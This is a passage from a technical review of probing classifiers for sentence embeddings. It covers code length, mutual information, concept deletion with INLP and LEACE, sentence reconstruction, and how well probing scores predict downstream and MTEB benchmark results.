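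Code length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On another part-of-speech dataset, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on the first layer of trained ELMo and 95.7% on the same layer of a version with random weights above the input layer. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained version and 294,000 for the random one. Zhang and Bowman had found a similar effect when they cut their probe's training data to 1%, and computing the online code already involves training on such small sets.

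These experiments used word vectors from a single model. For sentence embeddings, code length should be especially useful for detecting a property that training has made less prominent but not removed, because a probe will probably need more examples to find it.

### Can a vector contain more than its sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against choosing weak or selective probes. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much a vector $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

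$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the property $T$ without the sentence vector $R$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains with it. A probe's average cross-entropy loss in bits can't fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so $H(T)$ minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between $T$ and $R$. A better probe gives a tighter bound, which is a reason to use the best one available.

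They then show that, on this definition, an encoder can't add information about grammar. For a sentence $S$ and any function $f$,

$$I(T; S) \geq I(T; f(S)),$$

because processing can lose information but not create it. If every sentence gets a different output, someone could in principle recover the sentence from it, and the two sides are equal. BERT's vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same reasoning would apply to an untrained BERT.

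The proof concerns the vectors of all tokens together. It can fail to hold after pooling, since a plain average of fixed word vectors is the same for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". But the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different inputs give different vectors does cover the last-token vector of a left-to-right transformer, and averaging contextual vectors also seems unlikely to give two sentences exactly the same vector. If SBERT and DefSent both give every sentence its own vector, neither has lost any words in this strict sense, and they differ in how easily a probe can extract the words.

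For sentence embeddings, the difference that matters is how easily information can be extracted, because people use the vectors through cosines and small classifiers, not through an ideal decoder. Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that future work should focus on ease of extraction and define it more rigorously. Code length is one way to define it. The average saving from the code can't exceed the mutual information, but two encoders with the same mutual information can need codes of very different lengths.

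Their own experiments also show that it is hard to keep ease of extraction from affecting a probe's results. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 remained with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's fixed word vectors. In six of the eleven languages, however, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. This would be impossible with perfect probes, since BERT's vector identifies the word, which in turn determines the fastText vector. They attribute the result to limited training data, so even these strong probes partly measured how easy the information was to learn.

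Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks as well. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language includes memorising words. This is a fair objection to using selectivity as the only criterion for choosing a probe, but researchers still need the random-label score to check whether a probe could have reached its accuracy by memorising.

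### Different classifiers, different rankings

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested how much the design of sentence-level probing affects the results. They ran nine probing tasks on seven encoders, including InferSent, averaged BERT vectors and a random recurrent network. They used four classifiers and six training set sizes between 2,000 and 100,000 sentences, and correlated the encoders' scores across settings.

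Results from logistic regression and a multi-layer probe correlated most strongly, averaging 0.79 with a minimum of 0.48. The average for logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees, was 0.64. Naive Bayes results correlated only weakly with the others, averaging between 0.20 and 0.32. Changing only the training size mattered less, but even with the multi-layer probe, the correlation between results at two sizes could fall to 0.42.

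These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Eger and colleagues counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2, which with seven encoders means any correlation below about 0.55.

The most stable setting was logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences. The least stable sizes included 2,000 and SentEval's default of 100,000. But the study measured a size's stability by its average agreement with the other sizes, which puts the largest and smallest at a disadvantage. The study also warns that the settings that agree with most others don't necessarily give the right answer.

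Class balance can matter even more. For four two-way tasks, they made one class five or ten times as common as the other in the training data. On bigram shift and subject–verb agreement, the encoders' scores typically had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with those from balanced data. On subject number and on telling active from passive sentences, the correlation was typically zero. (Here too, moderate correlations may have counted as zero.)

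English results mostly did not hold for Turkish, Russian and Georgian. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets differed and the word content task had only 30 words instead of 1,000. An earlier study of English and Polish found that the results mostly agreed.

Differences of one or two points between encoders are unreliable if they come from a single probe at a single training size. The large gaps in the 2018 comparison by Conneau and colleagues are much less likely to depend on the choice of probe or training size. On word content, for example, the encoder trained on translation scored 58.3 and the one trained on parsing scored 10.3.

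### Does a probe work on other texts?

Most probing studies, including those that use SentEval, test the probe on sentences from the same source as its training data. A probe can therefore benefit from regularities that hold only in that source.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained five kinds of probe to predict language learners' proficiency levels from embeddings of their essays. The 6,049 essays came from nine collections in seven languages, and the seven embedding models had between 0.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested the probes both on held-out essays from the same mix of collections used in training and on a whole collection left out of training.

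The probes were scored with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels. It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for chance, and it penalises large errors more than small ones.

| | Same collections | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text, sentence and word length only | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Advantage of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

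The probes' average fell by about 35%, and they lost most of their advantage over three simple length measures. Larger models and non-linear probes didn't solve the problem. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of the collections, such as topic, language and task, rather than a general representation of proficiency.

Part of the drop in accuracy on a new collection may come from the labels. In one English collection, the proficiency levels came from judges who compared pairs of essays, while in a Portuguese collection they came from the course the learner attended. Even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would lose accuracy if "intermediate" meant something different in the new collection. The length-only baseline also fell, which fits this explanation. Tense and subject number have much clearer definitions, so probes for them may transfer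 better, but a high SentEval score alone can't show that they do.

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) probes language models for concepts such as ambition and envy, using a dataset designed to remove shortcuts. A language model writes the examples in pairs, one text with the concept and one without it, both following the structure of the same template. The probe then can't rely much on sentence structure, though the vocabulary of the two texts can still differ.

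They also propose training the probe on scrambled labels and testing it on the real ones. Almost any probe would pass this check, because scrambled labels contain nothing that could help on the test set. Shrinking the probe is more informative. Abdelwahab and colleagues got good accuracy with fewer than 80 weights, compared with 4,096 for a full linear probe on Llama 3 8B, and a probe that small can memorise much less.

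### Deleting a property and watching the model

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the vectors and measuring how much worse the model does its job. They train a linear probe with weights $w$ and remove the direction it relies on,

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w,$$

then train another probe on the result, and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing the commonest label. The method's name is Iterative Nullspace Projection, or INLP. As a control, they remove an equal number of random directions.

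"Amnesic Probing" tested whether BERT uses the information that probes detect by deleting that information and measuring the change in word prediction. With each word visible in the input, BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. Yet word prediction accuracy was still 94.2% after this information was deleted, so BERT's output layer apparently didn't need it. Deleting parts of speech or grammatical relations, however, greatly reduced accuracy. Across six properties, probing accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word prediction accuracy (about 0.09), though six is a small sample.

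It is hard to delete only the intended property. Removing grammatical relations took 738 directions, and BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared INLP with methods that alter the vectors less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of all the others. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy (%) after each deletion.

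| Deleted property | INLP, 2020 | Random directions | INLP, 2025 | Random directions | Mean projection | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 7.05 | 12.31 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 12.31 | 56.47 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 61.92 | 89.65 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 |

In the 2025 repetition, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP in two of three cases, so the INLP results in those two cases are not evidence that BERT uses the property. Removing the property with mean projection always did more damage than deleting random directions, but much less than INLP had done. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave the same pattern. So BERT does seem to use parts of speech and grammatical relations, but most of the original collapse came from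 losing other information.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to detect one property can also rely on features that encode another. Suppose the first entry of a vector encodes sentiment and the second encodes tense. The second entry is enough to identify the tense, but if sentiment and tense are correlated in the hardest training examples, a tense probe that maximises the margin between classes will also use the sentiment entry.

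For example, the probe might learn $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Deleting that direction turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). Both sentences started with a sentiment of 1, but now one has a sentiment of −0.32 and the other 1.6. A sentiment classifier that had never used tense would get worse, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had relied on tense.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) finds that all the leading methods trade completeness, or how fully they change the intended property, against selectivity, which here means how little they change others. Methods that switch a property to another value were more reliable than methods that delete it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) combines the two quantities as

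$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{completeness} \cdot \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}.$$

A method with perfect completeness and a selectivity of 0.5 would score 0.67. The paper measures the changes with additional probes, so the score also depends on how good those probes are.

The behaviour to test in a sentence encoder would be its performance on its training task. A researcher could remove tense information from SBERT's vectors and check whether its three-way entailment classifier gets worse, or remove it from DefSent's vectors and check whether its word predictions get worse. The SBERT test would require keeping the classifier after training.

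### Getting the sentence back

A fixed set of probing tasks can only measure what its designers thought to test. In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) instead trained a decoder for each of nine encoders to write out the original sentence from its vector. They trained each decoder on 1.4 million news sentences of at most 15 tokens and tested it on 10,000 others. They counted how often the output matched the sentence exactly and how often it had the right words in any order.

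One test sentence quotes a man named Stoller as saying that he is not sure. The decoder recovered nearly all the words from averaged word vectors, but it rearranged them and dropped the "not", which reversed the meaning. From SBERT's vector, it produced "i don't know" and a different name, which is further from the original wording but closer in meaning.

InferSent ranked first on exact matches and SBERT seventh, although both learned from entailment labels. The training signal alone therefore doesn't determine how much of a sentence a decoder can recover. InferSent's vectors have 4,096 entries and SBERT's have 1,024, and the networks differ too. Among outputs with the right words, SBERT had the second-highest share in the right order, so its vectors seem to make the exact words harder to recover than their order.

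The rankings were fairly stable when Kerscher and Eger used a simpler decoder or only 200,000 training sentences, with correlations of at least 0.80. But a decoder is a very powerful probe, and it learns which words usually follow each other, so it can predict some words even when the vector doesn't encode them. Running the same decoder with vectors from the wrong sentences would show how many words it can predict this way.

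Later decoders, such as SONAR's, do far better when the encoder's training includes reconstruction. This shows that the wording can be recovered from the embedding, but a small classifier might still extract it poorly.

### What should a comparison of two training signals report?

A researcher could test whether definition training preserves words better than entailment training by running the word content task on DefSent and SBERT with both a linear and a multi-layer probe, at several training sizes. The task has 1,000 possible words, so 10,000 training sentences provide about ten examples per word and 100,000 provide about a hundred. If DefSent led only at 10,000, SBERT's vectors would still contain the words, but a probe would need more examples to find them. If DefSent led with the linear probe but not with the multi-layer one, SBERT would probably store the words in a less linear form.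 The online code length would summarise the results across all training sizes in one number per encoder.

Probing results should also include the spread in accuracy across random seeds, for both encoders and probes, and the uncertainty from the limited number of test sentences. With 10,000 test sentences and 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.7 points. When two encoders are tested on the same sentences, counting the sentences that only one encoder's probe classifies correctly gives a more precise comparison than using their separate margins of error. If only DefSent's probe is correct on 300 sentences and only SBERT's on 220, the difference in accuracy is 0.8 points, or about 3.5 standard errors ($80/\sqrt{520}$).

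Finally, the researcher should test the same probes, without retraining, on sentences from another source, such as news or conversation, and compare them with a probe on averaged word vectors. For grammatical tasks, people or a second parser should label the new sentences, so that repeating the first parser's mistakes doesn't raise a probe's score. To claim that an encoder uses a property, the researcher would also need to delete that property from the embeddings with mean projection or LEACE, and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

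## Do probing scores predict how useful an embedding is?

Probing scores predict usefulness poorly, and a higher probing score sometimes goes with worse results on practical tasks. In the 2018 comparison by Conneau and colleagues, the BiLSTM with max pooling scored higher on nine of the ten probing tasks after learning to translate into French than after learning natural language inference (NLI). Yet the NLI version did better on eight of eleven downstream tasks. On the STS Benchmark it scored 76.6 against 68.8. (For this dataset, SentEval trains a small model to predict the human rating, instead of using the cosine.)

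The next table averages their results. "Nine probes" leaves out word content, which has its own column. Every row except the last uses the same BiLSTM.

| Training | Nine probes | Word content | Eleven downstream tasks | STS Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 83.9 | 10.3 | 67.2 | 36.1 |
| English–French | 78.3 | 58.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 |
| Reconstruction | 77.0 | 17.5 | 70.5 | 55.1 |
| Untrained | 73.4 | 88.8 | 76.2 | 70.2 |
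| Next sentence | 73.0 | 35.7 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| NLI | 69.5 | 87.3 | 80.4 | 76.6 |
| Averaged word vectors | 64.7 | 91.6 | 77.7 | 70.2 |

The first column ranks the encoders nearly in reverse order of their downstream average, with a Spearman correlation of −0.79. The downstream tasks evidently need little grammar. The parsing encoder is best on the nine probes but worst on the downstream tasks, where it scores nine points below the same network with random weights. Averaged word vectors contain no word order, yet they do about as well on these tasks as the translation encoder.

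Conneau and colleagues suggest that shallower features, such as which words occur, help more on current downstream tasks. Word content does correlate better with downstream scores, at 0.54 across the seven rows. But it can't be the whole explanation, because words are slightly easier to recover from the untrained encoder's embeddings than from the NLI encoder's, and the untrained encoder scores four points lower downstream.

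### How well InferSent's training transferred

NLI already looked like the best training task in 2017, when Conneau and colleagues tested InferSent, which was trained on NLI, on twelve transfer tasks (tasks it had not been trained on). InferSent trained in less than a day, while the best version of SkipThought took a month to train on 64 million sentences. InferSent scored higher than the original SkipThought on film reviews (79.9 to 76.5) and product reviews (84.6 to 80.1), but the original SkipThought scored higher on classifying question types (92.2 to 88.7) and on telling subjective from objective sentences (93.6 to 92.1).

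Much of InferSent's accuracy didn't come from its NLI training. The same network with random weights and pretrained word vectors scored 77.5 on film reviews and 81.3 on product reviews. Training mattered far more on a 2014 set of STS tests, where sentences were compared by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The correlation with human ratings was 0.39 for the untrained network and 0.68 for InferSent. Conneau and colleagues think this is because the NLI classifier receives the difference and the product of the two sentence vectors, which builds a notion of distance into the training.

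An encoder's score on its own training task doesn't reliably predict how useful its embeddings are either. A version that pooled with learned attention weights scored 82.5% on NLI, the training task, and one with mean pooling scored 78.2%. On the transfer tasks, the mean-pooling version was slightly better, at 81.7% against 81.0%. Conneau and colleagues suspect that learned attention let the network specialise in the parts of a sentence that matter for NLI.

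### Correlations across more than 40 embeddings

The 2018 study correlated probing scores with downstream scores across more than 40 embeddings. Word content correlated positively with every downstream task, but sentence length correlated negatively with most of them. After word content, odd man out and coordination inversion correlated positively with the most tasks.

Results for grammar were mixed. Scores on the top constituents, subject number and object number tasks correlated negatively with scores on several similarity and sentiment datasets. This may be partly because of how people rate similarity, since two sentences that differ only in the object's number mean nearly the same thing. SICK, one of the similarity datasets, also deliberately pairs active sentences with passive ones that mean the same, which would disadvantage an encoder that keeps the two structures far apart.

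Question classification correlated with more probing tasks than any other downstream task did. Conneau and colleagues leave the reason open, but the first phrase of a question ("How long", "Which city") may indicate a lot about the expected answer, which would make grammar more useful here than for sentiment. The parsing encoder's results fit this idea, since question classification is the only one of the eleven tasks on which it beat the untrained network (85.0 to 80.6).

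### What a correlation across models can show

If the aim is only to choose quickly among similar encoders, a stable correlation is useful whatever causes it. It is much weaker evidence that readable words make an embedding useful, because something else could raise both scores. Vector size is one candidate. If $x$ is the word content score, $y$ the downstream score and $z$ the vector size, the correlation between $x$ and $y$ with size held fixed is

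$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose word content and downstream scores correlate at 0.6, and encoder size correlates at 0.8 with the first and 0.75 with the second. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.6 − 0.8·0.75 = 0, so the relation would disappear among encoders of equal size. These numbers are invented, but Conneau and colleagues found that, with NLI training, larger encoders did better on both probing and downstream tasks.

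Pooling could explain the result for odd man out. Max-pooling BiLSTMs scored higher on that task than last-state ones, whatever their training. Max pooling also gave better downstream results, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the two kinds of pooling. The 40 embeddings also aren't independent, since the French, German and Finnish versions of one encoder are nearly copies of the same data point.

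The negative correlation for sentence length seems the least likely to hold elsewhere. It could come almost entirely from the reconstruction and parsing encoders, which encode length best and do badly on downstream tasks. *Learning Robust, Transferable Sentence Representations for Text Classification* (Ahmad, Bai and colleagues, 2018) gives scores for seven other encoders, including InferSent, ELMo and GenSen, which was trained on several tasks at once. Across these seven, the average score on six classification tasks has a correlation of 0.46 with the probing score for word content and 0.43 with the one for length. Seven encoders are too few to establish either figure, but there is no sign here that encoding length hurts downstream performance.

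A higher word content score does not always come with better downstream performance. In 2018, the NLI-trained ConvNet scored 29.2 on word content and averaged 76.5 on the downstream tasks, while the untrained max-pooling BiLSTM scored 88.8 and averaged 76.2. In 2020, Eger and colleagues called the relation between probing and downstream tasks unclear and cited three studies with contradictory claims about how much word content matters.

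### A classifier and a cosine reward different training

How useful an embedding is also depends on how a task uses it. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*, Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016) trained logistic regression on embeddings for six tasks, such as sentiment and question type. They also tested the same embeddings on two sets of rated sentence pairs, using only the cosine similarity between the two vectors. In the table, the first column is average accuracy and the other two are Spearman correlations times 100.

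| Training | Six classifier tasks | STS 2014, cosine | SICK, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sentences (SkipThought) | 83.8 | 27 | 57 |
| Dictionary definitions | 80.5 | 67 | 61 |
| Summed word vectors | 79.1 | 64 | 60 |
| Neighbouring sentences (FastSent) | 77.9 | 63 | 61 |
| Repairing damaged sentences | 77.7 | 17 | 46 |
| English–French | 75.5 | 43 | 47 |
| Image captions | 70.9 | 46 | 56 |

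SkipThought is the best of these with a classifier and second worst on STS 2014. FastSent learns from the same neighbouring sentences, but its loss is much simpler. It adds up the word vectors of a sentence to get $s$ and predicts each word $w$ of the neighbouring sentences with

$$p(w \mid s) = \frac{e^{s \cdot v_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s \cdot v_{w'}}},$$

where $v_w$ is an output vector for the word. Since $s$ enters the prediction only through dot products, sentences with similar neighbours tend to end up pointing in similar directions, which a cosine can detect. SkipThought's decoder is a recurrent network. It can transform the vector in complicated ways before predicting anything, so similar sentences don't have to be close together.

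Hill and colleagues give this explanation for the gap, and it applies equally to the translation and repair encoders. The comparison between FastSent and SkipThought is confounded, because FastSent also ignores word order and has only 100 dimensions, compared with SkipThought's 4,800.

Hill and colleagues also measured how consistent the tests are with each other, using Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency. Alpha was 0.90 for the classifier tasks, 0.93 for the cosine tasks and 0.81 for all of them together. Adding more tests of the same thing normally raises alpha, so the drop suggests that the two groups measure different properties.

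Sensitivity to word order doesn't help much on either group of tests. Encoders that are sensitive to it averaged 76.3 on the classifier tasks, and those that ignore it averaged 76.6. On the cosine tests, the order-sensitive encoders did clearly worse, scoring 0.42 against 0.55. A probe for swapped words could therefore hardly predict success on tests like these. Hill and colleagues consider whether sentences whose meaning depends on word order are rare in general or just underrepresented in the tests.

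Definition training did better in the original results than the 2017 InferSent paper suggests. The definition encoder had the best score on two of the six classifier tasks and the best overall STS score, and Hill and colleagues recommend it when the application is unknown. This encoder started from pretrained word vectors and ignored word order. A recurrent version trained on the same definitions did worse on both kinds of test.

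*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compares three vectors for the same sentence: the average over tokens, the start marker and a random token. The distance between these vectors was a poor guide to whether they performed alike on tests of grammar, meaning and reasoning.

### Training on several tasks at once

Adding one training task at a time to the same encoder is a better test than correlating unrelated models. In *Learning General Purpose Distributed Sentence Representations via Large Scale Multi-task Learning*, Subramanian, Trischler and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent encoder, later released as GenSen, on up to six tasks with 124 million sentence pairs in total. Each text-generation update used one randomly chosen task, and a batch of NLI pairs followed every ten of these updates. Each model trained for seven days, so extra tasks didn't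 bring extra training time.

When trained only to predict the next sentence, the encoder averaged 2.56 points below InferSent on ten downstream tasks. Adding translation into French and German closed the gap, and adding NLI put the encoder 0.99 points ahead. The lead grew to 1.33 points with a larger encoder, 1.44 after adding previous-sentence prediction, and 1.48 after adding parsing.

They also probed some of these encoders with the older tests by Adi and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, in which word content is tested with a yes-or-no question, so guessing scores 50%.

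| Training | Length | Word content | Word order | Active or passive | Tense | Top phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent (NLI only) | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 70.4 |
| Neighbouring sentences and translation | 86.8 | 75.7 | 81.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 77.1 |
| The same plus NLI | 88.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 77.1 |
| The same plus NLI and parsing | 93.7 | 75.5 | 83.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 80.7 |

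Training on several tasks did widen what the probes could read, except for individual words. But the probing gains and the downstream gains came from different tasks. Adding NLI raised the downstream average by about a point and hardly changed the probes. Adding parsing raised length by 5.6 points and top phrases by 3.6, and the downstream average barely moved. (The downstream test of parsing used the larger encoder, so the two steps don't match exactly.)

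Although the average for parsing stayed flat, scores on individual tasks changed. Entailment on SICK rose by 1.0 point and paraphrase detection by 0.8, while sentiment on SST fell by 1.3. Grammar seems to have helped a little on tasks that compare two sentences.

Training on more tasks usually means training on more data. *Multi-task Learning for Universal Sentence Embeddings* (Ahmad, Bai and colleagues, 2018) tried to separate the two effects by training encoders on NLI together with pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled as duplicates or not. With the full datasets, adding the Quora task improved transfer by an average of 0.69 points over training on SNLI alone. When the combined data was cut to about the size of SNLI, the gain was 0.26 points, so more than half of the small improvement may have come from the additional examples.

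Compared with an encoder trained only on the two NLI datasets, the two multi-task encoders scored 6.6 and 9.1 points higher on identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. They scored 6.9 and 4.1 points lower on sentence length, and about one point lower on word content. Attention to word senses plausibly helps an encoder recognize duplicate questions, while sentence length is of little help.

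In their other 2018 paper, Ahmad and colleagues found that GenSen beat InferSent on nine of SentEval's own ten probing tasks, including word content (96.7 to 90.5). This isn't a controlled comparison, since GenSen had more than 100 times as many training pairs. The probing classifier may also have been weak, because InferSent scored only 47.3 on top constituents, while Conneau and colleagues got 70.5 from a similar NLI encoder.

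### What current benchmarks measure

Developers now mostly compare embedding models on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The original version, described in *MTEB* (2022), covered eight types of task and 112 languages, and none of the more than 30 models tested was best at everything. The current English version, described in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), has 41 datasets covering seven types of task, none of which tests grammar or word content: retrieval, reranking, classification, clustering, pair classification, STS and summarisation.

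The benchmark has two overall scores. One averages all the datasets. The other averages within each type first,

$$\text{mean by type} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} s_{ki},$$

where $K$ is the number of types, $n_k$ the number of datasets of type $k$, and $s_{ki}$ a score. If a model averaged 60 on ten retrieval datasets and scored 30 on a single summarisation dataset, its mean over datasets would be 57.3 and its mean by type 45. A probe could therefore predict one of the two overall scores better than the other.

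Of MTEB's seven task types, only classification trains a classifier on the vectors, while the rest depend on distances between them. A probe is also a trained classifier, so given what Hill and colleagues found, there is little reason to expect it to predict distance-based scores well. This is still a guess, because no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have correlated linguistic probing scores with MTEB scores.

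The closest work on this question is *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026), which uses a geometric property, neighbourhood retention, instead of linguistic probes. The correlation between neighbourhood retention and MTEB scores ranged from 0.888 on one task to −0.230 on an entailment task. The paper attributes the negative correlation to MTEB's scoring of entailment, which treats close pairs as entailing and distant pairs as contradicting. "The dog sleeps" and "The dog is awake" contradict each other but share a topic, so a good embedding may well place them close together.

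Neither benchmark rankings nor probing scores are fully stable, which also limits how well one can predict the other. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) recomputes MTEB rankings with other ranking schemes. Agreement with the original order was high for German and Spanish clustering but only about 0.8 for Hindi. In the study by Eger and colleagues, scores from a linear and a multi-layer probe correlated at 0.79 on average. If we treat 0.8 and 0.79 as reliabilities, which is only roughly right, the highest correlation we could observe is about $\sqrt{0.8 \cdot 0.79}$, or 0.8, even if the underlying relation were perfect.

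Small differences near the top of a benchmark may also be weak evidence of usefulness. MTEB had no reliable estimates of human performance until *HUME* (2025) had people do 16 embedding tasks. The people averaged 77.6% and the best of 13 models averaged 80.1%, although models still did poorly in some languages with little training text.
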